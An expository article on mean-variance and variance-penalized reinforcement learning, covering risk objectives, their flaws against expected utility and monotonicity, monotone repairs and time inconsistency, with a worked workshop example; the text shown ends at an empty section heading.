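# Mean-variance and variance-penalized reinforcement learning

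## Returns, their variance and the mean-variance objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual goal is to maximize the average total reward. Mean-variance reinforcement learning adds a second goal, to keep the total from varying much between runs. Most work in the field measures this variation by the variance and subtracts a multiple of it from the mean, so the field is also commonly called variance-penalized reinforcement learning.

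The mean-variance objective comes from portfolio theory, where an investor weighs expected profit against the variance of that profit, but engineers also want consistent results. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a manufacturer that deposits material on the surface of components and wants to deposit as much as possible on each while keeping the components alike. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give renewable power systems, queues and inventories as further examples.

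### A machine with two speeds

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. For example, a workshop runs one machine for two hours. In the first hour the agent chooses a speed. Running slowly earns 10 dollars and leaves the machine working. Running fast earns 19 dollars but jams the machine with probability one half. The agent has no choice to make in the second hour, when a working machine earns 20 dollars and a jammed one earns nothing.

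A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to what the agent has seen. "Run slow" and "run fast" are both policies here, and so is tossing a coin between the two speeds. The return, written G, is the total reward of one run. Many tasks discount later rewards, multiplying each by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the slow policy returns 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 every time. The fast policy returns 19 + 18 = 37 if the machine survives and 19 if it jams, so its average return is also 28. The two policies are therefore equally good for an agent that maximizes only the expected return E[G].

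The variance separates the two. The total-return variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, over repeated runs of one policy:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²] = E[G²] − (E[G])².

The variance is 0 for the slow policy. For the fast policy, both outcomes lie 9 dollars from the mean, so the variance is 81 squared dollars and its square root, the standard deviation, is 9 dollars. The lucky run at 37 dollars contributes as much to the variance as the jam at 19 dollars.

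Discounting needs more care here than in ordinary reinforcement learning. A discount factor of 0.9 can be a weight on later rewards, as above, or it can stand for a 10% chance at each step that the process stops. The expected return is the same under both interpretations, but *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) contains a proof that the variance is smaller when the factor is a weight. If the workshop example instead has a 10% chance of closing after the first hour, the slow policy returns either 30 or 10. Its mean is still 28, but its variance rises from 0 to 36. The variance of the fast policy rises from 81 to 99.

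### Four ways to trade mean against variance

The choice is easy when the means are equal. Now suppose the price for fast work rises from 19 to 22 dollars. The fast policy then returns 40 or 22, with a mean of 31 and the same variance of 81. Whether an average gain of 3 dollars justifies that variance depends on the objective. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) lists four objectives in common use.

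| Objective | Form | What the designer sets | If all rewards are c times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance cap | maximise E[G] subject to Var(G) ≤ v | v, in squared dollars | v must become c²v |
| Floor on the mean | minimise Var(G) subject to E[G] ≥ m | m, in dollars | m must become cm |
| Variance penalty | maximise E[G] − λVar(G) | λ, per dollar | λ must become λ/c |
| Sharpe ratio | maximise E[G] / √Var(G) | nothing | no change |

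Mannor and Tsitsiklis reduce both problems, capping the variance and setting a floor on the mean, to one yes-or-no question: does any policy have a mean of at least m and a variance of at most v? A program that can answer this for any m and v can find the highest mean under a variance cap, or the lowest variance above a mean floor, by binary search.

In the penalized objective, the risk-aversion coefficient λ is how much mean return the designer would give up to remove one unit of variance. The slow policy scores 28 and the fast one scores 31 − 81λ, so the slow policy is better when λ exceeds 1/27.

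A cap on variance and a penalty on variance can lead to different policies. In the workshop, a variance cap of 45 rules out fast running, and the slow policy earns 28. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the speeds does better, with a mean of 29.5 and a variance of 42.75. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that randomised policies can improve on deterministic ones when variance is constrained. Under a penalty, randomising never helps. Even at λ = 1/27, where the slow and fast policies tie at 28, the coin-tossing agent scores about 27.92, because mixing two policies averages their means and variances but adds further variance whenever the means differ. Xia and Yu prove that, for tasks of fixed length, some deterministic policy is always among the best under the penalized objective, provided that it may depend on the history of the run. A designer with a hard limit on variance therefore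 cannot count on finding the best policy by tuning λ.

The Sharpe ratio is the mean return divided by its standard deviation. Financial analysts first subtract the return of a risk-free investment from the mean, but reinforcement learning versions usually omit this step. The ratio is attractive because it is familiar; Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, point out that mutual funds report it every year. As a training objective, it causes problems when the variance is zero or close to it, and when the mean is negative. The fast policy has a ratio of 31/9, or about 3.4, but the slow policy's ratio is undefined because its variance is zero. A policy that earned one cent with near certainty would beat any policy with an ordinary amount of risk. Tamar and colleagues therefore have to assume that the variance stays above some positive number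 under every policy. When the mean is negative, the ratio can favor the more erratic of two policies. With an average loss of 10, a standard deviation of 10 gives −1, while a standard deviation of 5 gives the lower score of −2.

### Why λ depends on the units of reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning it makes no difference to the best policy whether rewards are in dollars or in cents. With a variance penalty it does. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c², so the objective becomes

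cE[G] − λc²Var(G) = c(E[G] − cλVar(G)).

The factor c outside the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, but the one inside multiplies λ. In the workshop with λ = 0.02, the fast policy scores 31 − 1.62 = 29.38 in dollars and beats the slow policy's 28. In cents, the fast policy scores 3,100 − 0.02 × 810,000 = −13,100 and loses to the slow policy's 2,800, although only the unit of reward has changed. To keep the original preference, the designer also has to divide λ by 100, because λ is measured in inverse units of reward. A λ of 0.02 for rewards in dollars is equivalent to 0.0002 for rewards in cents.

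Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, requires of risk measures in general that converting a quantity from dollars to euros should not fundamentally change its risk. Variance does not meet this requirement, but the standard deviation does, because it scales in proportion to the mean. This is one argument for maximising the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, a criterion that Tamar and colleagues include in their list. The coefficient in that criterion has no units. With the variance penalty, a value of λ means little unless the scale of the rewards is also given, and values of λ from two different tasks are not comparable.

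A related problem arises even when the currency is fixed. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) considers an investor who divides wealth between a safe and a risky asset under a mean-variance objective with a constant risk-aversion coefficient. In the solution, the amount invested in the risky asset depends on the date but not on the investor's wealth, so someone with ten thousand dollars would buy as much stock as someone with ten million. The paper calls this "economically unreasonable", traces it to the constant coefficient and lets risk aversion vary with current wealth instead. Most reinforcement learning work keeps λ constant, which is easier to defend when the stakes of a task stay roughly the same from run to run.

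### Randomness and ignorance

All four objectives account for randomness in the environment but not for the agent's ignorance of it. Suppose that fast running, at the old price of 19 dollars, either always jams this particular machine or never does, and the agent does not yet know which. The fast policy then returns either 37 on every run or 19 on every run. In both cases its total-return variance and the penalty are zero, even though the agent's first fast run is as risky as before. A designer could include this uncertainty by modeling the machine's type as another random draw, but the standard definition fixes one environment and measures how much the return varies within it.

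Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, distinguish what they call internal variance from parametric variance. Internal variance is how much the returns vary when one policy is run many times from the same state of a perfectly known model. Parametric variance is how much the estimates of the expected return vary when each estimate comes from a model built on a fresh batch of data. More data reduces the parametric variance but does not change the internal variance.

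One study used records of about 1.72 million customers from a mail-order firm that decides which customers should get a catalogue. Across so many customers, the luck of individual sales averages out, so the firm needs to worry only about errors in its estimates. The estimated profit, averaged over the customer types in the model, was 5.88 dollars. The standard deviation of that estimate was roughly 35 cents across data sets of about 0.66 million transactions each, and fell to 16 cents with 16 million transactions. A penalty on total-return variance would not have suited this firm, because it would have penalized the randomness of individual sales, which hardly affected the firm's total.

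Current work sometimes conflates the variance of the return with the spread of the agent's value estimates. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, set out to maximise E[G] − λVar(G), but their algorithms replace Var(G) with the spread of the agent's value estimates during learning. One version keeps several tables of estimates, updates each with a random half of the experience, and uses how much they differ as the variance. Noisy returns do make the estimates noisy. But if the learning steps shrink over time, as the usual convergence conditions require, the tables converge to the same values even where the returns remain just as random. A rarely visited state can also look risky simply because the agent knows little about it. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty be bounded, not that it match the true variance. In a case study of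 superconductor manufacturing, one version cut the standard deviation of the return by 63%, so the substitute can work in practice, though the theory does not connect it to the variance-penalized objective.

### From portfolios to reinforcement learning

Markowitz (1952) began *Portfolio Selection* by criticising the rule that an investor should simply maximise expected return. Under this rule, no diversified portfolio is better than putting everything into the security with the highest expected return. Markowitz instead treated expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. Holding many securities does not remove all risk, because their returns move together. In his example, sixty railway shares are less well diversified than the same number spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. He called an attainable combination of mean and variance efficient if no other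 with at least the same mean has a lower variance, and no other with at most the same variance has a higher mean. These two conditions correspond to the floor and the cap in the table above. The model covers a single period, with one choice and one outcome, and takes the investor's beliefs about the securities as given.

In an MDP, the agent acts over many periods and can react to what has happened so far. *Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) credits Mandl, Jaquette and Sobel with starting the systematic study of reward variance in this setting. Sobel's 1982 paper, the one that later work cites most, gives formulas for the variance of the discounted return under a fixed policy. It also shows that the standard recursive methods for improving a policy do not carry over from the mean to the variance. In 1989 Filar, Kallenberg and Lee published *Variance-Penalized Markov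 Decision Processes*, which put the penalty into the objective itself and turned the search for a policy into a nonlinear program over the frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action. They penalized variability in rewards from step to step, which differs from the variance of the total. Meanwhile, researchers in finance developed their own multi-period theory. As Xia and Yu recount, Li and Ng found explicit solutions for multi-period portfolios in 2000, using a method that relies heavily on the structure of the portfolio problem.

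All of this work assumed a known model. Sato and Kobayashi (2001) introduced learning from experience in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Variance Penalized Markov Decision Problems*, and Gosavi (2009) later gave a learning algorithm for the kind of problem that Filar, Kallenberg and Lee had solved with known probabilities. Work became steadier from 2012, when Tamar and colleagues derived a formula for the variance of the total reward in episodic tasks. They used it to adjust a policy step by step towards a higher mean under a variance cap, or towards a higher Sharpe ratio, and proved that their algorithms converge to local optima. Five years later, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh still listed finding a risk criterion that is both meaningful and tractable as an open question, and described the results so far as "mainly negative".

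## When variance measures risk, and when it punishes gains

Economists usually judge a rule for choosing under risk by comparing it with expected utility theory. In this theory, a person assigns a number, called the utility, to every possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey a few axioms behaves this way. A risk-averse person's utility rises with money, but more and more slowly.

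The variance penalty violates one of the axioms, independence. Under this axiom, someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss that picks one of them. The workshop at λ = 1/27 is a counterexample, because the two speeds tie but a coin toss between them scores lower. No utility function produces that ranking, so defenders of variance make the weaker claim that, under certain conditions, the mean and variance are all, or nearly all, that an expected-utility maximizer needs to know about an option.

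The insurance theorist Karl Borch argued in 1969 that even this is wrong. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets. Each wins with probability one half and otherwise loses 5 dollars. Ticket A pays 25 dollars on a win, which gives it a mean of 10 and a variance of 225. Ticket B pays 45 dollars, which gives it a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. Someone who looks only at the means and variances could well be indifferent, since the ticket with the higher mean also has the higher variance. Under a variance penalty, both tickets score 4.375 at λ = 0.025, and ticket A scores higher at any larger λ. But ticket B is better, because it pays 20 dollars more on a win and loses the same amount otherwise.

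Ranking A above B violates monotonicity, the requirement that an option never rank below another if its outcome is at least as good in every case. Borch concluded that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Johnstone and Lindley find this too strong. In their view, the tickets show only that nobody can reasonably be indifferent between every pair of options with those two means and variances, though somebody may still find some pairs equally attractive.

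### Quadratic utility

The standard reply to Borch, which *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* credits to Baron, starts from a quadratic utility function, u(x) = 2ax − x². Its average is

E[u(X)] = 2aE[X] − (E[X])² − Var(X),

where X is any random payoff, such as the return of a policy. Only the mean and the variance appear on the right, so a person with this utility loses nothing by ignoring everything else about X. No other kind of utility will do if the distribution of X can be anything at all: *Elementary proof that mean–variance implies quadratic utility* (2011) establishes that expected utility fully justifies mean-variance ranking if and only if utility is quadratic.

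Quadratic utility rises until x = a and then falls, so a person with more than a dollars would prefer to lose some. Levy and Sarnat therefore accept quadratic utility only where all possible payoffs lie below this peak. Their condition rules out indifference between Borch's two tickets. A person with quadratic utility is indifferent when 20a − 325 = 40a − 1,025, which gives a = 35 and puts the 45-dollar prize past the peak. Anyone whose peak is at 45 or higher prefers ticket B.

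Quadratic utility is unrealistic even below its peak. A common measure of risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), equals 1/(a − x) here and grows without limit as x approaches a. A person with this utility would pay more to avoid the same bet as they got richer, while economists generally expect the opposite. *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* (Whelan, 2026) gives both the decline in utility past the peak and the growing risk aversion as reasons to look for a different justification.

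The penalized objective is not itself a quadratic expected utility, since it violates independence, but the two are closely related. The mean is the number from which the average squared distance of X is smallest, so

E[X] − λVar(X) = max over y of E[X − λ(X − y)²].

For a fixed y, the expression in the last brackets is a quadratic utility with its peak at y + 1/(2λ). A policy that maximizes the penalized objective therefore also maximizes the expected value of a quadratic utility whose peak lies 1/(2λ) above that policy's mean return. The designer sets only this distance, because the peak's position also depends on which policy is best.

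### Payoffs from one family

Another justification restricts the payoffs and leaves the utility function open. Suppose every available option has the form X = μ + σZ, where Z has the same distribution for all options and only the center μ and the spread σ differ. The normal distributions are such a family. The mean and variance then determine the whole distribution, and with it the expected utility for any utility function. In one case the result is exactly the variance penalty. For a normal X and the exponential utility u(x) = −exp(−bx),

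E[u(X)] = −exp(−b(μ − (b/2)σ²)),

so a person with this utility ranks normal payoffs by E[X] − λVar(X) with λ = b/2.

Borch's tickets show that this premise does not, in general, make a variance penalty rank payoffs correctly. The tickets belong to one family, since A pays 10 ± 15 and B pays 20 ± 25 with equal chances, but a penalty with λ above 0.025 still ranks A, the worse ticket, higher. When payoffs belong to one family, some function of mean and variance ranks them correctly, but that function need not be the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Normal payoffs avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. If two normal distributions have different spreads, the wider one has more probability in both extremes, so neither can be at least as good as the other in every case.

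Whelan objects that the premise rules out the skewness and fat tails of real asset returns. The premise also excludes many reinforcement learning tasks. The total of many small, nearly independent rewards is often close to normal, but the workshop's fast policy returns either 40 or 22. A single rare failure can skew the return, and variance doesn't show the direction of the skew. A gamble that wins $1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $9 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. The reverse gamble, which loses $1 nine times in ten and otherwise wins $9, has the same mean and variance.

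### Small risks

Markowitz himself relied on neither premise. The widespread belief that his method assumes normal returns or quadratic utility is, as Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, puts it, a confusion of sufficient with necessary conditions. His own justification is an approximation. When X never strays far from its mean m, a smooth utility function U is almost a parabola over the relevant range, and

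E[U(X)] ≈ U(m) + ½U″(m)Var(X).

The term in U′(m) drops out because deviations from the mean average zero. Dividing the variance term by U′(m) converts it into dollars and gives a penalty with λ = −U″(m)/(2U′(m)). If U is the logarithm of final wealth, λ is 1/(2m), so the appropriate penalty shrinks as the person gets richer. In this case the approximating parabola peaks at twice the expected wealth, and it is badly inaccurate only for outcomes that would nearly wipe out the person's money, nearly double it, or increase it even more.

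Levy and Markowitz tested the approximation in 1979 on historical data, and Markowitz (2012) summarizes the results in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*. For each of 149 investment company portfolios, they compared the average utility of its annual gains with an estimate based only on the mean and variance. The correlation between the two was 0.997 for logarithmic utility and 0.999 for square-root utility.

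The approximation was worse when gains were more spread out, as the theory predicts. For annual gains on 97 individual stocks, the correlation under logarithmic utility fell to 0.880. It rose to 0.995 for monthly gains, and to 0.998 for annual gains on random portfolios of five or six stocks.

The method also failed for extremely cautious investors. With the utility −exp(−b(1 + R)), where R is the gain as a fraction of the sum invested, the correlation was 0.949 for b = 3, 0.855 for b = 5 and 0.447 for b = 10. Levy and Markowitz called the utility function with b = 10 "pathologically risk averse". An investor with this function would prefer a guaranteed gain of 10% to a coin toss between no gain and a blank check. Few people would, so Levy and Markowitz did not count this failure against the method.

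Choosing from a list of 149 portfolios is an easier test of the approximation than searching for the best portfolio, because a search may find exactly those portfolios whose expected utility the approximation overstates. Kroll, Levy and Markowitz therefore examined the choice among infinitely many portfolios in *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984). Markowitz considers the evidence from this and later studies generally supportive, even for portfolios of ten call options, whose payoffs are far from normal. He says the approximation may do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios, which investors buy largely with borrowed money. Investors who accept a small error need fewer estimates and less computing time, and don't have to know their utility function. Markowitz also challenges advocates of other risk measures either to explain why they reject expected utility or to show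 that their measure approximates it better.

Whelan sees a gap in the usual derivation for portfolios. The mean m depends on the portfolio, so U″(m) changes as the investor adjusts the portfolio. Textbooks avoid this by assuming that risky assets earn hardly more on average than safe ones. Whelan instead approximates utility around the wealth the investor would have with only safe assets. The resulting portfolio contains risky assets in the same proportions as Markowitz's, but slightly less of them in total. This gives a version of Tobin's 1958 separation theorem, in which investors with different attitudes to risk should all hold the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much of it they hold.

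Whelan then added the next term of the approximation, which takes skewness into account, and tested the result on US data from 1926 to 2026. With one stock index and one bond index, the extra term raised the total risky investment by 8 to 14% but changed the share of stocks in it by less than two percentage points.

This evidence is more reassuring for investors than for reinforcement learning. Whelan's derivation relies on a portfolio's gain being a weighted sum of the gains on its parts, and the returns of policies do not combine in this way. Levy and Markowitz's best results come from diversified funds, where the good and bad luck of many companies largely cancels out. A return that depends on whether one machine jams is more like the return on a single stock. Returns also tend to vary more over longer runs, just as annual gains vary more than monthly ones.

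### Where more reward lowers the score

When none of the three premises holds, the variance penalty can count a gain as a loss. Suppose that X takes the value xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and that one of these values rises slightly while the others stay the same. For each dollar of increase, E[X] rises by pᵢ, E[X²] by 2pᵢxᵢ and (E[X])² by 2pᵢE[X]. The score E[X] − λVar(X) therefore changes at the rate

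pᵢ[1 − 2λ(xᵢ − E[X])].

This is positive only while xᵢ is less than 1/(2λ) above the mean. Beyond that point, which is the peak of the quadratic utility described earlier, more reward lowers the score.

In the workshop example, λ = 0.1 puts the limit 5 dollars above the mean. The fast policy returns 40 or 22 dollars, with a mean of 31, so its lucky runs are 9 dollars above the mean. Its score is 31 − 8.1 = 22.9. If a customer adds a bonus of 1 dollar whenever the machine survives, the mean rises to 31.5, but the variance rises to 90.25 and the score falls to about 22.5.

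Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences*, use the limit to define a domain of monotonicity, the set of payoffs that never exceed their own mean by more than 1/(2λ). If two payoffs are in this set and one is at least as good as the other in every case, it never scores lower. For any payoff outside the set, there are payoffs arbitrarily close to it that are better but score lower, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*.

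A designer can stay inside the domain by keeping λ small. If all returns in a task lie in a range of width w, none can be more than w above the mean, so any λ up to 1/(2w) is safe. But the variance is at most w²/4, so with a safe λ the penalty never exceeds w/8, which may be too small to change the agent's behavior. Returns in the workshop range from 22 to 40, so the largest λ this rule allows is 1/36, while the agent starts to prefer slow running only above 1/27. The rule is cautious, since the fast policy stays within the domain up to λ = 1/18, but a designer who doesn't know which policies the agent will discover can't check each one.

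### Refusing a free lottery ticket

The violation is easiest to see with a gift. A free lottery ticket pays M dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its mean is pM and its variance p(1 − p)M², so its score is

pM − λp(1 − p)M² = pM[1 − λ(1 − p)M].

Suppose a free lottery ticket pays M dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise, and its score is the mean payoff minus λ times the variance, or pM − λp(1 − p)M². This score falls below zero, the score for having no ticket, once M exceeds 1/(λ(1 − p)). For λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, it rises to 2.5 at a prize of 10 dollars, then falls to zero at 20 and −7.5 at 30. An agent that maximizes this score would therefore turn down a free coin toss that pays 30 dollars on heads and nothing on tails.

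Making the prize more likely raises the limit but doesn't remove it. With p = 0.99 and the same λ, the limit is 1,000 dollars. The agent would refuse a free ticket with a 99% chance of winning 1,001 dollars, because the 1% chance of getting nothing creates a variance of about 9,900.

Replacing the variance with the standard deviation does not help. The mean minus λ standard deviations gives the ticket a score of

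M[p − λ√(p(1 − p))],

which is negative whenever p is below λ²/(1 + λ²). The size of the prize no longer matters, only the odds. For λ = 1 the agent refuses every free ticket that wins less than half the time. For λ = 0.1 it refuses those that win less than about once in 101 draws, whether the prize is a cent or a million dollars. Every positive λ has such a limit. The criterion therefore meets Royset's requirement that a change of currency should not matter, but still violates monotonicity.

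The Sharpe ratio has the same defect. *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean–Variance Preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2026) compares two investments, each with three equally likely payoffs.

| Payoffs | Mean | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.811 |
| −0.3, 0.6, 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.122 | 0.802 |
| −0.3, 0.6, 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.735 | 0.816 |

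The second investment is never worse than the first and pays twice as much in the best case, but its ratio is lower. The last row shows the second investment after its owner gives away 0.9 in the best case, which raises the ratio above both others. Giving away more would lower it again. Differentiating the ratio shows that, if the mean is positive, raising a payoff improves the ratio only while that payoff is less than Var(X)/E[X] above the mean. In the last row, Var(X)/E[X] = 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, and the best-case payoff of 1.5 is exactly 0.9 above the mean.

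### Setting the surplus aside

If giving money away improves the score, the criterion can allow for this in advance. Maccheroni and colleagues proposed monotone mean-variance utility, which scores a payoff only after the agent has set aside whatever surplus would lower the score:

max over Y ≥ 0 of E[X − Y] − λVar(X − Y).

The surplus Y can depend on the outcome but cannot be negative. The agent keeps this surplus but leaves it out of the calculation. A better payoff can no longer score lower, because the agent could always leave out the improvement and recover the original score. The new score equals the mean-variance score wherever the latter is monotone, and Maccheroni and colleagues show that it approximates the mean-variance score better than any other monotone criterion.

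The best choice of Y cuts off everything above a cap k, which satisfies

k = E[min(X, k)] + 1/(2λ).

The highest capped payoff therefore equals the limit from the previous section. Maccheroni and colleagues give the example of two investments with equally likely payoffs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 5. With λ = 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second scores only about 0.56, even though it is better. The cap is 2.5 for both, so each capped investment pays 1, 2, 2.5 or 2.5. Both then have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.375, which gives a score of 1.625.

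Černý and colleagues describe the same repair in terms of utility. The classical score is the maximum over y of an expected quadratic utility. Monotone utility replaces each parabola with a curve that follows it up to the peak and then stays level, so further gains neither raise nor lower utility. *On the computation of optimal monotone mean variance portfolios* (2012) uses this link to simplify computing the best portfolio. It also extends the criterion to some payoffs with infinite variance. If only the gains are extreme, capping them keeps the score finite.

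### When the repair changes the decision

The classical and monotone criteria assign different scores to many payoffs, but they often lead to the same choice of portfolio. The choices can differ only if the payoff of the best portfolio under the classical criterion sometimes exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2λ).

Final wealth never reaches the limit in a complete market, where investors can buy a payoff tied to any event at a positive price. *Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Semimartingale Markets* (Li, Liang and Pang, 2024) shows that a classical investor in such a market buys the most wealth for the events in which wealth is cheapest. Wealth would reach the limit only in an event for which it cost nothing, and there is no such event because all prices are positive.

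When prices are continuous, the two criteria share their solutions even in incomplete markets. Trybuła and Zawisza (2019) found this in *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* for a market with an additional source of risk that nobody can trade. Strub and Li extended the result to continuous prices in general. Hu, Shi and Xu (2023), in *Constrained monotone mean-variance problem with random coefficients*, proved it for markets in which average gains and volatility vary randomly and the investor faces certain trading restrictions, such as a ban on short selling.

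The optimal strategy of Černý and colleagues helps explain these results. The monotone investor has a ceiling on wealth and keeps the risky investment proportional to the remaining distance from it. The investor therefore sells as wealth approaches the ceiling, and wealth can pass it only if the price jumps suddenly. After such a jump, the monotone investor stops investing and keeps the surplus, while the classical investor would improve the mean-variance objective by losing it.

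Li and colleagues report that in one standard model, jumps make a difference only if they can exceed the inverse of the market price of risk, which measures how much extra gain the market offers for bearing risk. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone*, works out in general when an investor can take money out and improve the ratio of mean to spread for what remains.

The agreement depends on constant small adjustments, which most MDPs do not allow. The workshop agent chooses one speed and then waits to see whether the machine jams. This resembles a single-period investment, for which Wang and colleagues find that the classical and monotone criteria lead to significantly different portfolios.

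### Making every gain count

Monotone utility never lowers the score for a gain, but it often doesn't raise it. The two investments paying 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 5 get the same score, although the second is clearly better. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent with this utility could choose either one, and could choose differently each time.

The cap also affects decisions without a tie. Suppose that in the workshop, with λ = 0.1, a lucky fast run returned a million dollars instead of 40, while an unlucky one still returned 22. Monotone utility would still give the fast policy 24.5, so the slow policy would still score higher with its certain 28.

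Wang and colleagues repair this with strictly monotone mean-variance utility. They start from another way to write the classical score, as a worst case over weights W that average 1:

min over W of E[WX] + (E[W²] − 1)/(4λ).

A cautious agent gives more weight to bad outcomes and less to good ones, and the second term limits how far the weights can move from 1. The weights that give the minimum are W = 1 − 2λ(X − E[X]). They are negative for outcomes more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, so raising such an outcome lowers the score. Monotone utility takes the same minimum but allows only weights of at least zero. Strictly monotone utility requires each weight to be at least some positive number ζ, which is less than 1 and can differ between outcomes. If ζ is the same for all outcomes, any improvement raises the score by at least ζ times its average size.

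For the free lottery ticket with p = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the three criteria give these scores:

| Prize in dollars | Classical | Monotone | Strictly monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.625 |
| 30 | −7.5 | 2.5 | 8.125 |
| 1,000 | −24,500 | 2.5 | 250.625 |

With the same settings, the fast policy in the workshop overtakes the slow one once a lucky run returns more than 43.50 dollars. The drawback is a second parameter, which the designer has to choose in advance and which matters more than one might expect. At a prize of 10 dollars, the strictly monotone score already differs from the classical score, even though the classical score has not yet begun to fall. Wang and colleagues find that even with continuous prices, the strictly monotone criterion can lead to a different portfolio than the other two criteria, depending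 on ζ.

### Tasks where a surplus is unwanted

All these repairs assume that a higher return is better. Mannor and Tsitsiklis concede that mean-variance optimization "sometimes leads to counterintuitive policies", but they defend it for tasks like their deposition example, in which the manufacturer also wants the components to be alike. An unusually thick layer undermines that uniformity as much as an unusually thin one. Variance suits this goal because the average squared difference in thickness between two components from independent runs is exactly twice the variance, so the penalty λVar(G) is λ/2 times that average.

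In such a task, the apparent violation of monotonicity is justified. Extra material on one component does not make the batch better, and it stays on the component. Monotone utility would therefore be the wrong choice, because it assumes that the agent can set a surplus aside. Measures that count only shortfalls, such as semivariance, would also be unsuitable because they would not penalize the thick layers. This reasoning does not apply to rewards like money, because a bonus leaves the workshop owner better off and the owner can always save it or give it away.

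## Why the best plan changes over time

The objections so far apply even to a single choice, but repeated choices add another problem. An agent can work out the best plan at the start, follow it for a few steps, and then find that the rest of the plan is no longer best, even though neither the objective nor λ has changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it stops the standard method for solving MDPs from working.

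### Bellman's principle

The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest expected reward that the agent can still earn from state s at step t. Then

Vₜ(s) = max over actions of E[R + Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where R is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. This recursion relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: if a plan is best from the start, whatever remains of it at a later point is best from there.

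The principle holds for the mean because the overall mean return is the probability-weighted average of the mean returns in each branch of the future. Formally, E[G] = E[E[G | H]], where G is the return and H is everything the agent has seen after the first step. Raising the mean return in one branch raises the overall mean by that amount times the branch's probability, whatever the agent does in other branches, so the agent can optimize each branch separately.

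The variance has an extra term:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | H)] + Var(E[G | H]).

The first term is the average variance within the branches, and the second measures how far apart their means are. The second term counts at the start, but once the agent has reached one branch, the others are no longer possible and the term drops out of its calculation.

The source of the trouble is the squared mean in Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])². For two branches with probabilities p and 1 − p and mean returns m and n,

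(E[G])² = p²m² + 2p(1 − p)mn + (1 − p)²n².

The middle term multiplies the means of two branches that never occur in the same run. The agent's best plan in one branch therefore depends on what it would have done in the other.

### A reward the agent plans to refuse

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a two-step MDP to show that an agent under a variance cap can do better if it keeps track of the reward it has collected. The same MDP shows what happens under a penalty. In the first step, the agent can either stop with a return of 0 or gamble. The gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. After gambling, the agent can take an extra reward of 1 or leave it. It has four plans for this second step:

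| When the agent takes the extra 1 | Return | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| Only after bad luck | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only after good luck | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Never | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25λ |

Whether the agent should take the extra reward after good luck depends on what it would do after bad luck. With λ = 1, taking the reward after good luck raises the score from 1 to 1.25 if the agent would also take it after bad luck, but lowers the score from 0.25 to 0 if it would not.

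For λ below 2, the best plan is always to take the extra reward. For λ above 2, the best plan is to take it only after bad luck, because the return is then 1 whether or not the agent is lucky. But after good luck, the agent already has 1 and can get 2 by taking the extra reward. Neither choice adds variance at that point, so taking the reward scores 2 and refusing it scores 1 for any λ, and the agent takes the reward it had planned to refuse.

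Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a general pattern in which an agent that receives unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. The agent would do this only if it were bound to its original plan.

### Three kinds of agent

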